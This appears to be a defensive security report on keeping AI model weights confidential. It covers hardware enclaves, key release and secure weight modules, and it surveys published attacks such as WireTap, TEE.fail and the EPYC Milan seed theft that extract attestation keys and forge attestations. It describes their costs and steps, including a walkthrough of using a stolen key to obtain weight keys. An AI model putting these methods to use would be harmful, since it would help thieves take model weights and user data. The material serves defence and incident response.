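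The draft describes two possible remedies. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for a type of accelerator called a neural processing unit, which leaves the host processor out of the trusted computing base. The accelerator isolates its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations run in the approved sequence. The second is to merge many small operations into a few large ones, known as fused kernels, and verify that neither the pieces nor their combinations can leak data. A developer could do this without the chip maker's help, but the software would be more complicated. The draft leaves open whether either approach can support training, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings.

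The other gaps concern the hardware. The draft calls for tamper protection wherever weights exist in readable form, including the compute cores and memory, and suggests that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion. It also states that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. This is slightly too broad, since NVIDIA claims resistance to simple bus probes, but that resistance would hardly matter against a state with a laboratory.

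Chip makers need years to add such features. The SL5 Task Force, which published the draft, wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, but it doesn't know whether suitable accelerators will exist by then. It advises developers to approach chip makers before the architecture is fixed, and to test a sample of chips on delivery. Testers could try to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned firmware, and both attempts should fail.

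### A device that only runs the model

For level 5, RAND proposed that the weights never leave a specialised device. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) develops this proposal and calls the device a secure weight module. The module would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would use fixed hardware with a small set of commands for running the model, and would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers.

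The chip would keep weights in a write-once store, separate from the memory for inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed pathways would let weights flow into the calculation but not to the output. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. Because such a chip is simpler than a general-purpose GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it has the properties they want. Gekker and colleagues consider this kind of proof impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

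The company would need the data key mainly to deliver the weights. It could in principle destroy the key afterwards, since the module would hold the weights permanently. The company would still need keys for attestation and updates, and Gekker and colleagues call for an early decision about who generates, holds and rotates them. Their claim that key management in TEE systems defaults to the hardware vendor is true of attestation keys, but a developer can already create and control the key to its weights.

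Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to take several years. Its accelerator would be far more complex than anything inside today's HSMs, and nobody has built an interface that limits how much a model's answers reveal about its weights. To limit this, they suggest returning only the most likely next tokens, hiding the model's reasoning or adding carefully measured noise. They report that leading firms estimate tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years. Their target is for the module to slow the model by less than 10 percent.

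Experts at their workshop ranked the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities, and confidential computing fourth. The module was not among the ten priorities they ranked most cost-effective. The proposal is not independent support for RAND's original idea, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both reports.

### Disguised weights on an untrusted GPU

Phones and laptops often have an enclave but no confidential GPU, and the enclave is too small for a large model. Some researchers therefore give the untrusted GPU an obfuscated copy of the weights and keep the secret used for the obfuscation in the enclave. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example.

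The enclave receives the model's decryption key after attestation, decrypts the weights and disguises them with random matrices. For a single layer with weights W, the principle is:

disguised weights = P × W × Q

The matrices P and Q stay in the enclave. When a user sends an input x, the enclave multiplies it by the inverse of P, and the GPU multiplies the result by the disguised weights. P and its inverse cancel, leaving x × W × Q, and the enclave removes Q to get the true answer. Steps that aren't matrix multiplications need a more elaborate disguise. Amulet links the layers so that the GPU can run the whole model before returning a result to the enclave. Each request therefore crosses the enclave's boundary only twice, however large the model is.

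Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on models ranging from ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to GPT-2. It took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the models unprotected, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running them entirely in the enclave. Accuracy hardly changed. They also offer a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals.

That slowdown is much larger than the few percent that NVIDIA reports for a confidential GPU, so disguise makes sense mainly where no such GPU is available. The example model is also hundreds of times larger than the biggest GPT-2. Amulet doesn't hide the user's data, because it assumes that the user owns the device, so the hospital couldn't rely on it to protect its data on a rented server.

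Disguising the weights also changes the secret the company has to guard from the data key to the matrices P and Q. Once the enclave has made the disguised copy, it no longer needs the data key to run the model. But the disguised weights stay in memory that the attacker can read, so anyone who learns P and Q can recover the originals.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) exploited the reuse of such a secret in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. Even assuming that the enclave itself was perfect, they recovered the secrets protecting one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and found that the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights.

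The vulnerability comes from reusing precomputed noise to save time. The systems studied add secret noise to the data before sending it to the GPU and subtract the noise's effect afterwards. Calculating that effect for fresh noise would require the enclave to do the heavy multiplication meant for the GPU. The designs therefore prepare a small fixed set of noise values in advance and mix them differently for each request. The mixtures look random but always come from the same small set, so an attacker who observes enough requests can separate the noise from the data. Reusing the noise values is the same kind of mistake as repeating a nonce in AES-GCM.

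Saini and colleagues exploited this reuse to break the confidentiality of a design called TransLinkGuard. In two other designs, Soter and TSQP, the reuse let a dishonest host alter the GPU's results without failing the enclave's checks. Amulet disguises the weights differently, so these attacks don't show that it is broken. But it also builds its disguise once and uses it for every request, so anyone assessing it should check whether its proof still holds after an attacker has observed a very large number of requests.

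## Attacks that have taken keys out of the hardware

Researchers have extracted keys from Intel and AMD server processors that should have kept them secret from everyone, in some cases with every security patch installed. How much an attacker gains depends on which key is stolen.

| Key taken | What the thief can do | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A secret in one enclave's memory | Use that secret | One model, if the secret is its data key |
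| One machine's sealing key | Open the files that the enclave program sealed on that machine, including old copies | Every secret in those files |
| An attestation key | Sign false attestations on any computer | Every key that a broker would release to that machine |

An attestation key is the most damaging key to lose. Suppose a thief has stolen one from a server that the company's release policy accepts. The thief generates a key pair on an ordinary laptop, then writes a statement that lists the audited program's measurement, debug mode off, the latest firmware and a hash of the new public key. Signed with the stolen key, the statement passes every check in the policy. The broker encrypts the data key to the laptop's public key and logs a normal release, although no enclave took part and the audited program's protections never applied. The thief can repeat the request for each model that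 the policy allows on that server, and can also pose as the service and collect the hospital's notes.

### Secrets in one enclave's memory

A server's processor encrypts enclave data before sending it to the memory modules, so an attacker who taps the connection sees only ciphertext. But current server processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the memory key changes. The attacker can therefore tell when a value repeats at an address, and can recognise a value whose ciphertext they already know.

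This doesn't directly reveal a random data key, because the key's 32 bytes fill two 16-byte encryption blocks, and each block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many to list in advance. It does endanger programs whose memory use depends on a secret. For example, a program that creates elliptic-curve signatures often looks up entries in a small table, and its private key determines which ones. An attacker who recognises the entries can work out the private key.

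In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) watched the memory traffic of AMD's Zen 5 processors using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. They recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running in an SEV-SNP virtual machine. OpenSSL's developers had written that code so that its running time didn't depend on the key, and AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted enclave memory from the host's software, but neither precaution works against a device on the memory bus.

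They also attacked an application in an SGX enclave and extracted a private key that it used to agree on shared secrets. The key pair that an enclave generates for a request to the broker can be used in the same way. A thief with a passive tap can't read the data key directly, but might therefore recover the enclave's private key and use it to decrypt a recording of the broker's reply. Generating a fresh key pair for each request helps less here than against slower leaks, because Chuang and colleagues needed only one signing operation to recover an Intel attestation key.

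In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer to make two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. A program with permission to use one address can then reach data stored under the other. Intel describes the result as arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. An attacker with that access could read the data key itself.

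### A machine's sealing key

SGAxe, an attack published in 2020, exploited a flaw in Intel processors that leaked data from the cache, the small, fast memory inside the chip. The researchers used it to recover the sealing key of Intel's quoting enclave, the program that signs SGX attestations. With that key, they decrypted the sealed file on disk that held the enclave's attestation key.

Intel's attestation service still accepted the machine as trustworthy, and the machine had all the updates available at the time. Intel responded with new microcode and a procedure called TCB recovery, in which patched machines get new attestation keys and verifiers stop accepting the old patch level.

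### Attestation keys on Intel processors

In 2018, Foreshadow had also extracted an SGX attestation key using only software on the host. It read enclave data from the cache by exploiting speculative execution, the work a processor starts before determining whether the program needs it. Intel changed the microcode to clear that cache when the processor leaves an enclave, and replaced the attestation keys through TCB recovery.

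Both attacks affected EPID, Intel's older attestation method, which hid the identity of the signing machine. A verifier that received a thousand attestations couldn't tell whether they came from a thousand machines or from one stolen key, so a single theft cast doubt on every machine in the group. Under Intel's newer method, DCAP, a certificate identifies the processor. Intel vouches for each processor's provisioning certification key, which certifies the quoting enclave's attestation key. The attestation key then signs the statements that a broker receives.

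WireTap, disclosed in 2025, extracted the last key in this chain, the quoting enclave's signing key. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the researchers recovered it by placing a passive interposer in an SGX server with DDR4 memory. They could then forge attestations that a verifier couldn't distinguish from real ones. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and was all available second-hand.

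Battering RAM extracted the key above it. The team's conference abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026), puts the cost of its DDR4 interposer at $50. KU Leuven says the attacker needs limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

TEE.fail extended the passive attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and operators had used figures like that to argue that only a well-funded laboratory could tap a memory bus. Chuang and colleagues built theirs with tweezers, a soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser. They also needed control of the host's operating system, because their device could monitor only one of the server's memory channels and they had to get the relevant data onto that channel.

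Researchers recovered the provisioning certification key of an Intel machine whose status was "UpToDate", meaning that Intel knew of no missing patches. They used it to certify their own attestation keys, which could then sign any SGX or TDX report they chose. TDX depends on this key because Intel keeps it in an SGX enclave that serves both systems, so a company that runs only TDX virtual machines is still exposed if someone steals the key from SGX.

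The forgery also defeated the check on the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model front end that passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing without running in any enclave. Normally the measured program in the CPU enclave checks that the GPU evidence comes from its own server, but that program isn't running if a thief has forged the CPU's attestation.

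### False attestations on AMD processors

The cheap hardware attacks on SEV-SNP attestation have worked without taking AMD's attestation key. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) broke attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module. The attack made the module create the same kind of double address, or alias, that Battering RAM uses. AMD responded with firmware that looks for aliases when the server starts. *Past the Perimeter* (TU Graz, 2026) explains that Battering RAM gets past this check because its interposer creates the alias while the server is running. Keysight describes the attack on SEV-SNP as a replay of old memory contents.

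The difference matters to a broker because an attacker who can only deceive the processor needs the tampered-with server for each false attestation, while one who has the key can forge attestations without it.

#### The root seed of EPYC Milan

In 2026 an attack did take the secret behind AMD's attestation keys, and it needed no hardware. AMD designed SEV-SNP so that breaking old firmware wouldn't let an attacker impersonate new firmware. Each chip has a 256-bit root seed in its fuses. At startup, the chip puts the seed through a hash function many times and gives the firmware only the result. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255, and for one layer of firmware the rule is:

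value for version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Version 20's value is the seed hashed 235 times, and version 21's is the seed hashed 234 times. Hashing version 21's value once more gives version 20's, but nobody can reverse the hash, so an attacker who breaks version 20 can't sign as version 21. The scheme fails only if someone obtains the root seed, from which they can calculate every version's value.

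Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite the flash chip that stores its firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely through the server's management controller. Researchers had extracted the same seed in 2021 by disturbing the processor's voltage, but they had to open the server. Shen and Qin's methods permanently alter the processor's fuses, but the attacker can still use the seed on any other computer. SEV-SNP sealing keys are normally derived from the VCEK, so the attacker could probably calculate those too.

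The attack's first stage, which the researchers call MilanLaunchy, runs unauthorised code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes this stage as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that current firmware prevents. The second stage extracts the seed. When the researchers reported it, AMD answered that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack begins with a known flaw.

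Patched firmware resists the first stage, as AMD says, but a hostile host can restore the old firmware because the code that loads it is part of the silicon and accepts old versions. AMD relied on the version chain to expose the old firmware in the attestation. The second stage lets the attacker sign as any version, so Shen and Qin have the better argument on this point. They demonstrated the theft only on Milan. Because AMD issues certificates separately for each processor generation, a company can respond by refusing to release weight keys to any Milan server.

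#### Preconditions, costs and patches

| Attack | Platform | Access needed | Equipment | Taken | Can a patch stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Intel SGX | Software on the host | None | Attestation key | Yes |
| SGAxe, 2020 | Intel SGX | Software on the host | None | Sealing key, then attestation key | Yes |
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | No key, but false attestations | Yes |
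| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical access to the motherboard | About $50 | SGX provisioning key. On AMD, no key but false attestations | No |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | No |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel provisioning key. On AMD, an application's signing keys | No |
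| Milan seed theft, 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its firmware | None | Root seed of the attestation keys | AMD plans none |

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't deny that the interposers work, but both consider such attacks out of scope. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel accepts that the passive attack now reaches its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but says this doesn't change its position. AMD therefore announces no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and points to an earlier technical paper that set out the exclusion.

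The vendors have been consistent, but many of their customers want protection from the operator of the data centre. Chuang and colleagues note that the designers of server enclaves relied on the operator for physical security, while many applications use enclaves to avoid trusting it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, likewise describes enclaves as a protection against the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the server.

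RAND's level 4 requires the enclave itself to include protection against physical attacks, which the vendors say SEV-SNP and TDX don't promise. This gap is hard to dismiss as theoretical, because level 4 concerns attacks by intelligence agencies and the interposers cost less than a laptop.

These experiments also seem to weaken NVIDIA's position, which counts a probe on the server's memory among the basic attacks that its confidential GPUs should resist. That memory belongs to the Intel or AMD processor, whose enclave handles the data key, and it didn't resist a probe in these experiments, whatever protection the GPU adds.

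Intel once sold processors with better memory encryption. SGX on desktop and laptop processors changed an input to the encryption on every write, so a repeated value gave a different ciphertext each time. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The older design could hold only about a two-thousandth of the example model. Intel has indicated that microcode can't change the encryption engine in current processors, so the flaw will last as long as the servers do. Placing memory in the same package as the processor would also make it harder to tap, although De Meulemeester and colleagues list inflexibility and limited size as drawbacks.

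### On a customer's premises

A developer that installs its model in a customer's building gives that customer physical control of the server, even though the customer is the party it wants to keep from the weights. The customer can open the case, leave equipment attached for weeks and choose what the operating system does, with nobody from the developer there to notice. This access meets every precondition of TEE.fail. The customer might spend less than $1,000 to obtain weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A contract and the fear of being caught may still deter a customer such as a bank, but they would also deter it if the server had no enclave.

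The same attack is much harder in a well-guarded data centre, because the thief has to enter the building, reach the right rack, install a device in a server that a business is using and take over its operating system. Thiergart and colleagues want level 5 facilities to follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Their draft adds double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in, shielded racks for the machines that process the weights, and two-person control over access.

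Those guards protect only the servers inside the data center. They don't help if the release policy also accepts a server that the thief bought and attacked at home, and they don't stop the theft from Milan processors, because a remote administrator can carry it out. They also don't help if the cloud provider is the adversary, since they work for the provider.

### Which defences would have worked

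In the table, the broker applies each defence alone. "Elsewhere" means the thief attacked a server outside the company's list or the approved data centre.

| Attack | Require current firmware | Accept only listed machines | Check the location | Use a tamper-resistant enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow and SGAxe | Yes, once Intel had a patch | No, because EPID hid the machine's identity | Only if elsewhere | No |
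| BadRAM | Yes, once AMD had a patch | Only if elsewhere | Only if elsewhere | Yes |
| Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail | No | Only if elsewhere | Only if elsewhere | Yes, if it detects the interposer |
| Milan seed theft | No | Only if elsewhere | Only if elsewhere | No |

#### Revoking keys and requiring patches

Revoking an attestation key can't stop the first theft, because somebody has to learn of the theft before acting. The server may show nothing unusual, since the thief can use the stolen key from another computer. Revocation did work after Foreshadow and SGAxe, because Intel first fixed the vulnerabilities with microcode updates, so the new keys stayed secret. *SGX.fail*, a survey of attacks on SGX, contrasts this recovery procedure with AMD's earlier SEV, which offered none. AMD's older chips had one permanent attestation key, so an update couldn't replace a stolen one. Intel's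 procedure fails against an interposer, because the server's owner can take the replacement key in the same way as the original.

Requiring a minimum firmware version stops attacks that exploit flaws a firmware update can fix. For example, a flaw in AMD's signature check for microcode let an administrator load malicious microcode. AMD released updates, and an enclave can confirm from its attestation report that the server has them.

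AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for another flaw, but notes that the boot loader's version number didn't change in the package for Milan. A broker that compared only that number couldn't tell a fixed server from a vulnerable one. AMD points instead to a bit in the platform information, which the broker's policy has to check separately.

#### Listing machines

A list of approved processors is the lowest-overhead way to stop a thief who attacks their own server. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one chip, so a key stolen from that server can't pass for the key of a listed machine. *TEE Anchor* recommends listing permanent chip identifiers instead of attestation keys, which change with every firmware update. In its tests, the additional check took about 5 milliseconds.

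The broker must take the chip's identifier from a source that the thief can't forge. An SEV-SNP attestation report contains the identifier, but anyone who holds the stolen key can put any number there, so the broker should compare it with the identifier in AMD's certificate. The broker can't make this comparison if the server signs with a VLEK, the key that AMD derives for a cloud provider, because a VLEK's certificate identifies the provider rather than a single chip.

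A list doesn't help if the thief attacks a listed machine. A server on a customer's premises is the obvious target, since the developer has to list it to let it run the model. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its suppliers. Someone might open a server during shipping, copy its attestation key and send the server on. The organisation would then list the server, unaware that its key had been copied. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting the platform's keys at installation, which SGX supports.

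Intel has built a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner of a server signs a certificate for it. The scheme covers only SGX and TDX. With any of these schemes, the owner can withdraw a machine immediately, without waiting for the chip maker to revoke the machine's key.

#### Proving the location

A chip identifier doesn't reveal where the chip is. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025) propose linking the enclave's attestation to a TPM in the cloud provider's server. The provider certifies its TPMs, so a valid signature from one is evidence that the enclave runs in the provider's data centre. *TEE Anchor* objects that TPMs have had flaws of their own, and cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one. Those delays hardly matter for a model that takes minutes to load.

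A thief who can forge an attestation can also name any TPM in it, including one in a server rented from the provider. The check therefore has to show that the TPM and the processor belong to the same machine. An evaluator should ask for a test in which the two come from different servers.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a public register of chips and their locations. Its members may inspect a server in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must approve each addition. This is slow, but the company doesn't have to rely on the provider's claim about where a server is. Each entry records a past inspection, though, and someone could move or open the server afterwards.

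Proving a server's location does not make the server safe if that location is hostile. If the server is in the customer's building, an accurate location check confirms that the customer has physical access to it.

#### Enclosing the server

A tamper-resistant enclosure addresses the physical attacks directly, including those on a listed server that an attacker has obtained. It would have to surround the processor, the memory modules and the connections between them, and erase the keys when someone opens it. A locked case with a seal gives much less protection, because the seal reveals the break-in only after the thief has the key.

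Such an enclosure would hinder ordinary maintenance, since replacing a faulty memory module would trigger it. Every repair would mean installing the server's keys again. The enclosure also wouldn't have stopped the theft from Milan processors, or Foreshadow and SGAxe before it, because those attackers never touched the machine.

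## What to do when a key is exposed or lost

A key can leak without any attack on the hardware. A program may write it to a log, a developer may paste it into a build script, or a nightly backup may copy the disk it was on. RAND gives examples of similar carelessness with other secrets. Dozens of AWS administrator keys turned up in public packages on PyPI, the main library of Python software. About 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted to the code-sharing site GitHub contain an unprotected password, key or similar secret.

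Scanners find many of these secrets by their format, but a data key is 32 random bytes and looks like any other binary data. The company therefore has to keep the key from reaching such places, for example by switching off crash dumps in the measured program and making sure that no build script or backup job handles a live key.

From security level 2 up, RAND recommends that developers either prevent stray plaintext copies of the weights or regularly search the internal network for them. A search for terabyte-sized files would miss a copy that a researcher had split into pieces or reduced to 4-bit precision, so the developer also has to ask the people who made copies. RAND recommends making it easy for employees to report a lost laptop without being blamed, and the same should apply to reporting a forgotten copy of the weights.

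### The signing key that left Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group, which investigators link to the Chinese government, had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. Microsoft's servers used such keys to sign the tokens that identify users to a mail system, so the hackers could forge tokens.

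The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel that included experts from industry. Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced these keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process led to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail system checked tokens let it open government and business accounts too.

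Nobody has established how the key got out. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally gave this explanation:

1. A signing system crashed in April 2021, and a software fault left the key in the crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory.
2. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging system on the corporate network, where a scanner failed to notice the key.
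3. The hackers took over the account of an engineer who could reach that system.

But Microsoft had never found a crash dump that contained the key. It realised its mistake soon after publishing the post and admitted it to the Board in November 2023, but didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions. In the correction, Microsoft said it still thought it most likely that operational errors let the key out and that the hackers reached it through an engineer's account. The Board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the theft happened. The company had considered 46 hypotheses, including that an insider took the key when it was created and that the hackers had a quantum computer that could break the cryptography.

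The crash dump is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed route for the theft, and a good reason to control debugging files. An enclave that never released its memory in readable form would have closed that route, but it is impossible to say whether it would have prevented this theft.

Part of the difficulty was that Microsoft hadn't kept the logs that could have shown the key being taken in a suspected 2021 break-in. A model developer's log of key releases is small, so the company can keep it for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

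The US State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert it had written for a log that came only with a more expensive licence. The theft of a weight key would be harder to notice, because a thief can decrypt a stolen weight file on another computer without contacting the company's servers.

According to the Board's timeline, Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June and by 27 June had also cleared stored credentials from the other systems that relied on it. (The timeline puts the cancellation two days before Microsoft worked out that the hackers were using this key, without explaining why.) The hackers switched to phishing almost at once, which suggested that their forged tokens had stopped working. They kept what they had already downloaded, including about 60,000 State Department emails.

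### The first three actions

The right response depends on which secret leaked. The table assumes that the attacker may already have copied files from the company's storage.

| What leaked | What the attacker can read | First three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | Every copy of the weights encrypted under it, including old backups | 1. Block access to those files and backups. 2. Save the download logs and look for copying. 3. Re-encrypt the weights under a new data key and delete the old files |
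| Wrapping key | Every data key it wrapped, and so the weights under each | 1. Block access to the wrapped keys and encrypted weights. 2. List every data key it wrapped. 3. Create a new wrapping key and new data keys, then re-encrypt |
| Sealing key | Every file that the enclave program sealed on that machine | 1. Stop releasing keys to the machine. 2. Treat every secret in its sealed files as leaked. 3. Patch or replace the machine before it receives new keys |
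| Attestation key | Any key the broker would release to that machine, and data that users send to a fake enclave | 1. Remove the machine from the approved list. 2. Match each logged release to a real enclave start. 3. Treat the data key in any unmatched release as leaked |
| Broker administrator's access | Any key that the administrator could make the broker release | 1. Disable the account and freeze the policy. 2. Take the broker offline and save its logs. 3. Compare the policy with the last approved copy and investigate every release since then |

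In each row of the table, the company stops further access before it changes any keys. Taking the broker offline doesn't interrupt servers that have already loaded the model, so the company can do it on suspicion alone. At this stage it should disable a leaked wrapping key rather than destroy it, because it may lose its own access to the weights if the key is deleted before the new encrypted copies exist.

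A leaked sealing key lets a thief write sealed files as well as read them. *SGAxe*, the attack on Intel processors described earlier, compromised both the secrecy and the integrity of an enclave's stored data. The thief could plant a sealed file containing a data key of their choice or a looser release policy. The company shouldn't restore anything from that machine's sealed files without checking it against another source.

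Some companies have found it commercially impossible to refuse compromised machines. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website of the SGX.fail survey, describes PowerDVD, a program that plays encrypted Blu-ray discs and protected their keys with SGX. Its maker, CyberLink, accepted processors with known flaws because it couldn't expect home users to install firmware updates. The researchers took the attestation keys from one such machine and ran CyberLink's program outside SGX. The company's server couldn't detect this and sent them the disc keys. A model developer has fewer machines to deal with and can reserve the right in its contracts to refuse outdated ones.

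### What a new key can't undo

A forged token works only if a server accepts it, so Microsoft could stop the forgeries from working by telling its servers to reject tokens signed with the stolen key. A broker can likewise refuse a stolen attestation key. But someone who has a data key and the matching encrypted file can decrypt the weights on any computer without anyone's approval, whatever the company does afterwards.

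Changing the key, or rotation, protects only the copies that the company encrypts later. The company can't disable stolen weights the way it can a stolen password, and they still run after it has trained a better model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Rotation also means different things for different keys. Suppose the company runs its one-terabyte model on ten servers, each with its own encrypted copy and 32-byte data key. One wrapping key protects all ten data keys. Assume that the KMS takes 50 milliseconds to rewrap a key, and that each server can read, decrypt, re-encrypt and write 2 GB of weights per second.

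| | Rewrap the data keys | Re-encrypt the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data to process | 320 bytes | 10 TB |
| Time with all ten servers working at once | Half a second for the KMS | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| Time for one server after another | Half a second for the KMS | 83 minutes |
| Can someone with the old wrapping key and old wrapped data keys read the current files? | Yes | No |
| Can that person read encrypted weights copied earlier? | Yes | Yes |

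Re-encryption processes about 31 billion times as much data but is still quick. At a tenth of the assumed speed, ten servers working together would finish in 83 minutes. Each server also needs a second terabyte of space until it has checked the new copy.

Rewrapping is enough for routine changes, such as when a wrapping key reaches its planned age, but not after a leak. Rewrapping leaves the data keys unchanged, so a thief who has the old wrapping key and an old wrapped data key can still unwrap that data key and decrypt the current weights. The company can save time by only rewrapping if it is certain that nobody copied the wrapped data keys, but these are tiny files that are often stored beside the weights and in every backup.

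How soon the company blocks access to the old files matters more than how fast it re-encrypts them. A thief with a fast connection can copy a terabyte of files in under fifteen minutes, and may finish first if the company starts re-encrypting before it blocks downloads.

If the logs show that someone with the key also took the encrypted file, the company should treat that version of the model as stolen. Re-encrypting it still protects it from other thieves, but not from the one who already has it, so the company can only limit the consequences. RAND expects a developer at level 2 to report severe breaches to law enforcement and others affected. The company should also avoid releasing later versions as small sets of changes to the stolen weights, since the thief would need to steal only the changes.

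### One secret in every enclave

Secret Network, a blockchain designed to keep transactions private, shows how much one leaked key can expose. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers, called nodes, maintain. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that users encrypted their transactions to a single public key. An SGX enclave on each node held the matching private key, decrypted the transactions, processed them and put the encrypted results on the ledger. The private key came from a master secret, the consensus seed, which every enclave shared so that any node could process any transaction.

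In 2022 the SGX.fail researchers extracted the seed. They bought a PC whose processor had a publicly known flaw and followed the network's ordinary instructions for adding a node. The PC's enclave passed attestation, received the seed and sealed a copy to disk. The researchers then exploited the flaw to read the seed when the enclave unsealed that copy.

Anyone with the seed could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began, along with the private records of programs running on it. The ledger is public, so an attacker could get the ciphertext without stealing it. The researchers proved that they had the seed by signing a message with a key derived from it, and say that they then disposed of the live network's keys. The seed didn't let anyone alter the ledger, so users' funds were generally safe.

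The processor flaw had been public since 9 August 2022 and a patch existed, but Intel's attestation service still accepted unpatched machines because Intel gives computer makers time to distribute updates. Intel originally planned to start refusing unpatched machines in March 2023, seven months after disclosure, and later moved the date up to November 2022. A company that waits for the chip maker to reject a vulnerable processor may therefore leave its weight keys exposed for months. The researchers suggest automatically freezing admission of new machines as soon as a serious flaw becomes public.

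Secret Network's developers responded quickly after the researchers contacted them at the start of October:

1. On 4 October they blocked all new nodes by cancelling the credentials that nodes needed to register.
2. On 2 November they ejected the vulnerable nodes, deleted those nodes' secrets and began readmitting machines with safe processors.
3. They limited new nodes to server-class hardware.
4. They started building a way to change the seed, which the network had lacked.

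The two sides disagree about whether anyone else got the seed. Secret Network (2022) was "confident that no data leakage has occurred". It counted about 20 vulnerable machines that had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and traced nearly all the others to known operators. But *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes a way to give a vulnerable machine a sealed copy of the seed without registering the machine on the ledger, so the count could miss a careful attacker. Secret Network considered this method implausible.

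The researchers' caution seems better founded, because an attacker who obtained the sealed file before the freeze could extract the seed years later. Deleting the secrets on an ejected node doesn't delete copies that its operator saved elsewhere. Secret Network itself said that changing the seed limits any compromise to historical data.

The new controls proved useful when researchers disclosed WireTap in 2025. On a test network, a forged enclave had joined as a genuine node and read confidential data. Secret Network suspended new nodes, restricted the network to a list of trusted ones and changed the seed as a precaution. The list doesn't keep out a trusted operator who attacks their own server. When TEE.fail extended the attack to newer processors, Secret Network told users and operators that they didn't need to do anything more.

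#### Separate keys for versions, sites and periods

A model developer can use many independent keys instead of a master secret like the consensus seed. How much this helps depends on which copies of the weights share a key. Suppose the developer keeps four versions of its model at ten sites.

If one data key encrypts all four model versions, a single leak exposes all of them. A separate key for each version limits the loss to one version, which is the largest gain available. Using a different key for each version at each of the ten sites brings the total to 40, but every site holds the same weights, so a thief needs only one site's key and encrypted file to get the whole model. Site keys still help because the thief must get the key and the file from the same site, the company can tell where the leak happened, and it can replace one encrypted copy without touching the other nine.

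Using a new key for each period stops an old key from opening new files. This would have helped against a thief like Storm-0558, which was still using a 2016 key in 2023. But if the weights haven't changed, a thief with last year's key and last year's file still has the current model. Changing keys protects more when the contents change too, as with successive training snapshots.

The keys also have to be independent. Secret Network derived its other seeds from the consensus seed, so using separate seeds gave no protection once the consensus seed was exposed. Similarly, if 40 keys are derived from one root key or wrapped by one wrapping key, anyone who obtains that key can recover all 40. Each version should have its own random data keys and its own wrapping key, preferably with different people controlling the release policies.

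### When nobody has the key

Using more keys also increases the chance of losing one. A chip may fail, someone may delete a sealed file, or an administrator may destroy the wrong wrapping key. The company then cannot decrypt its own weights.

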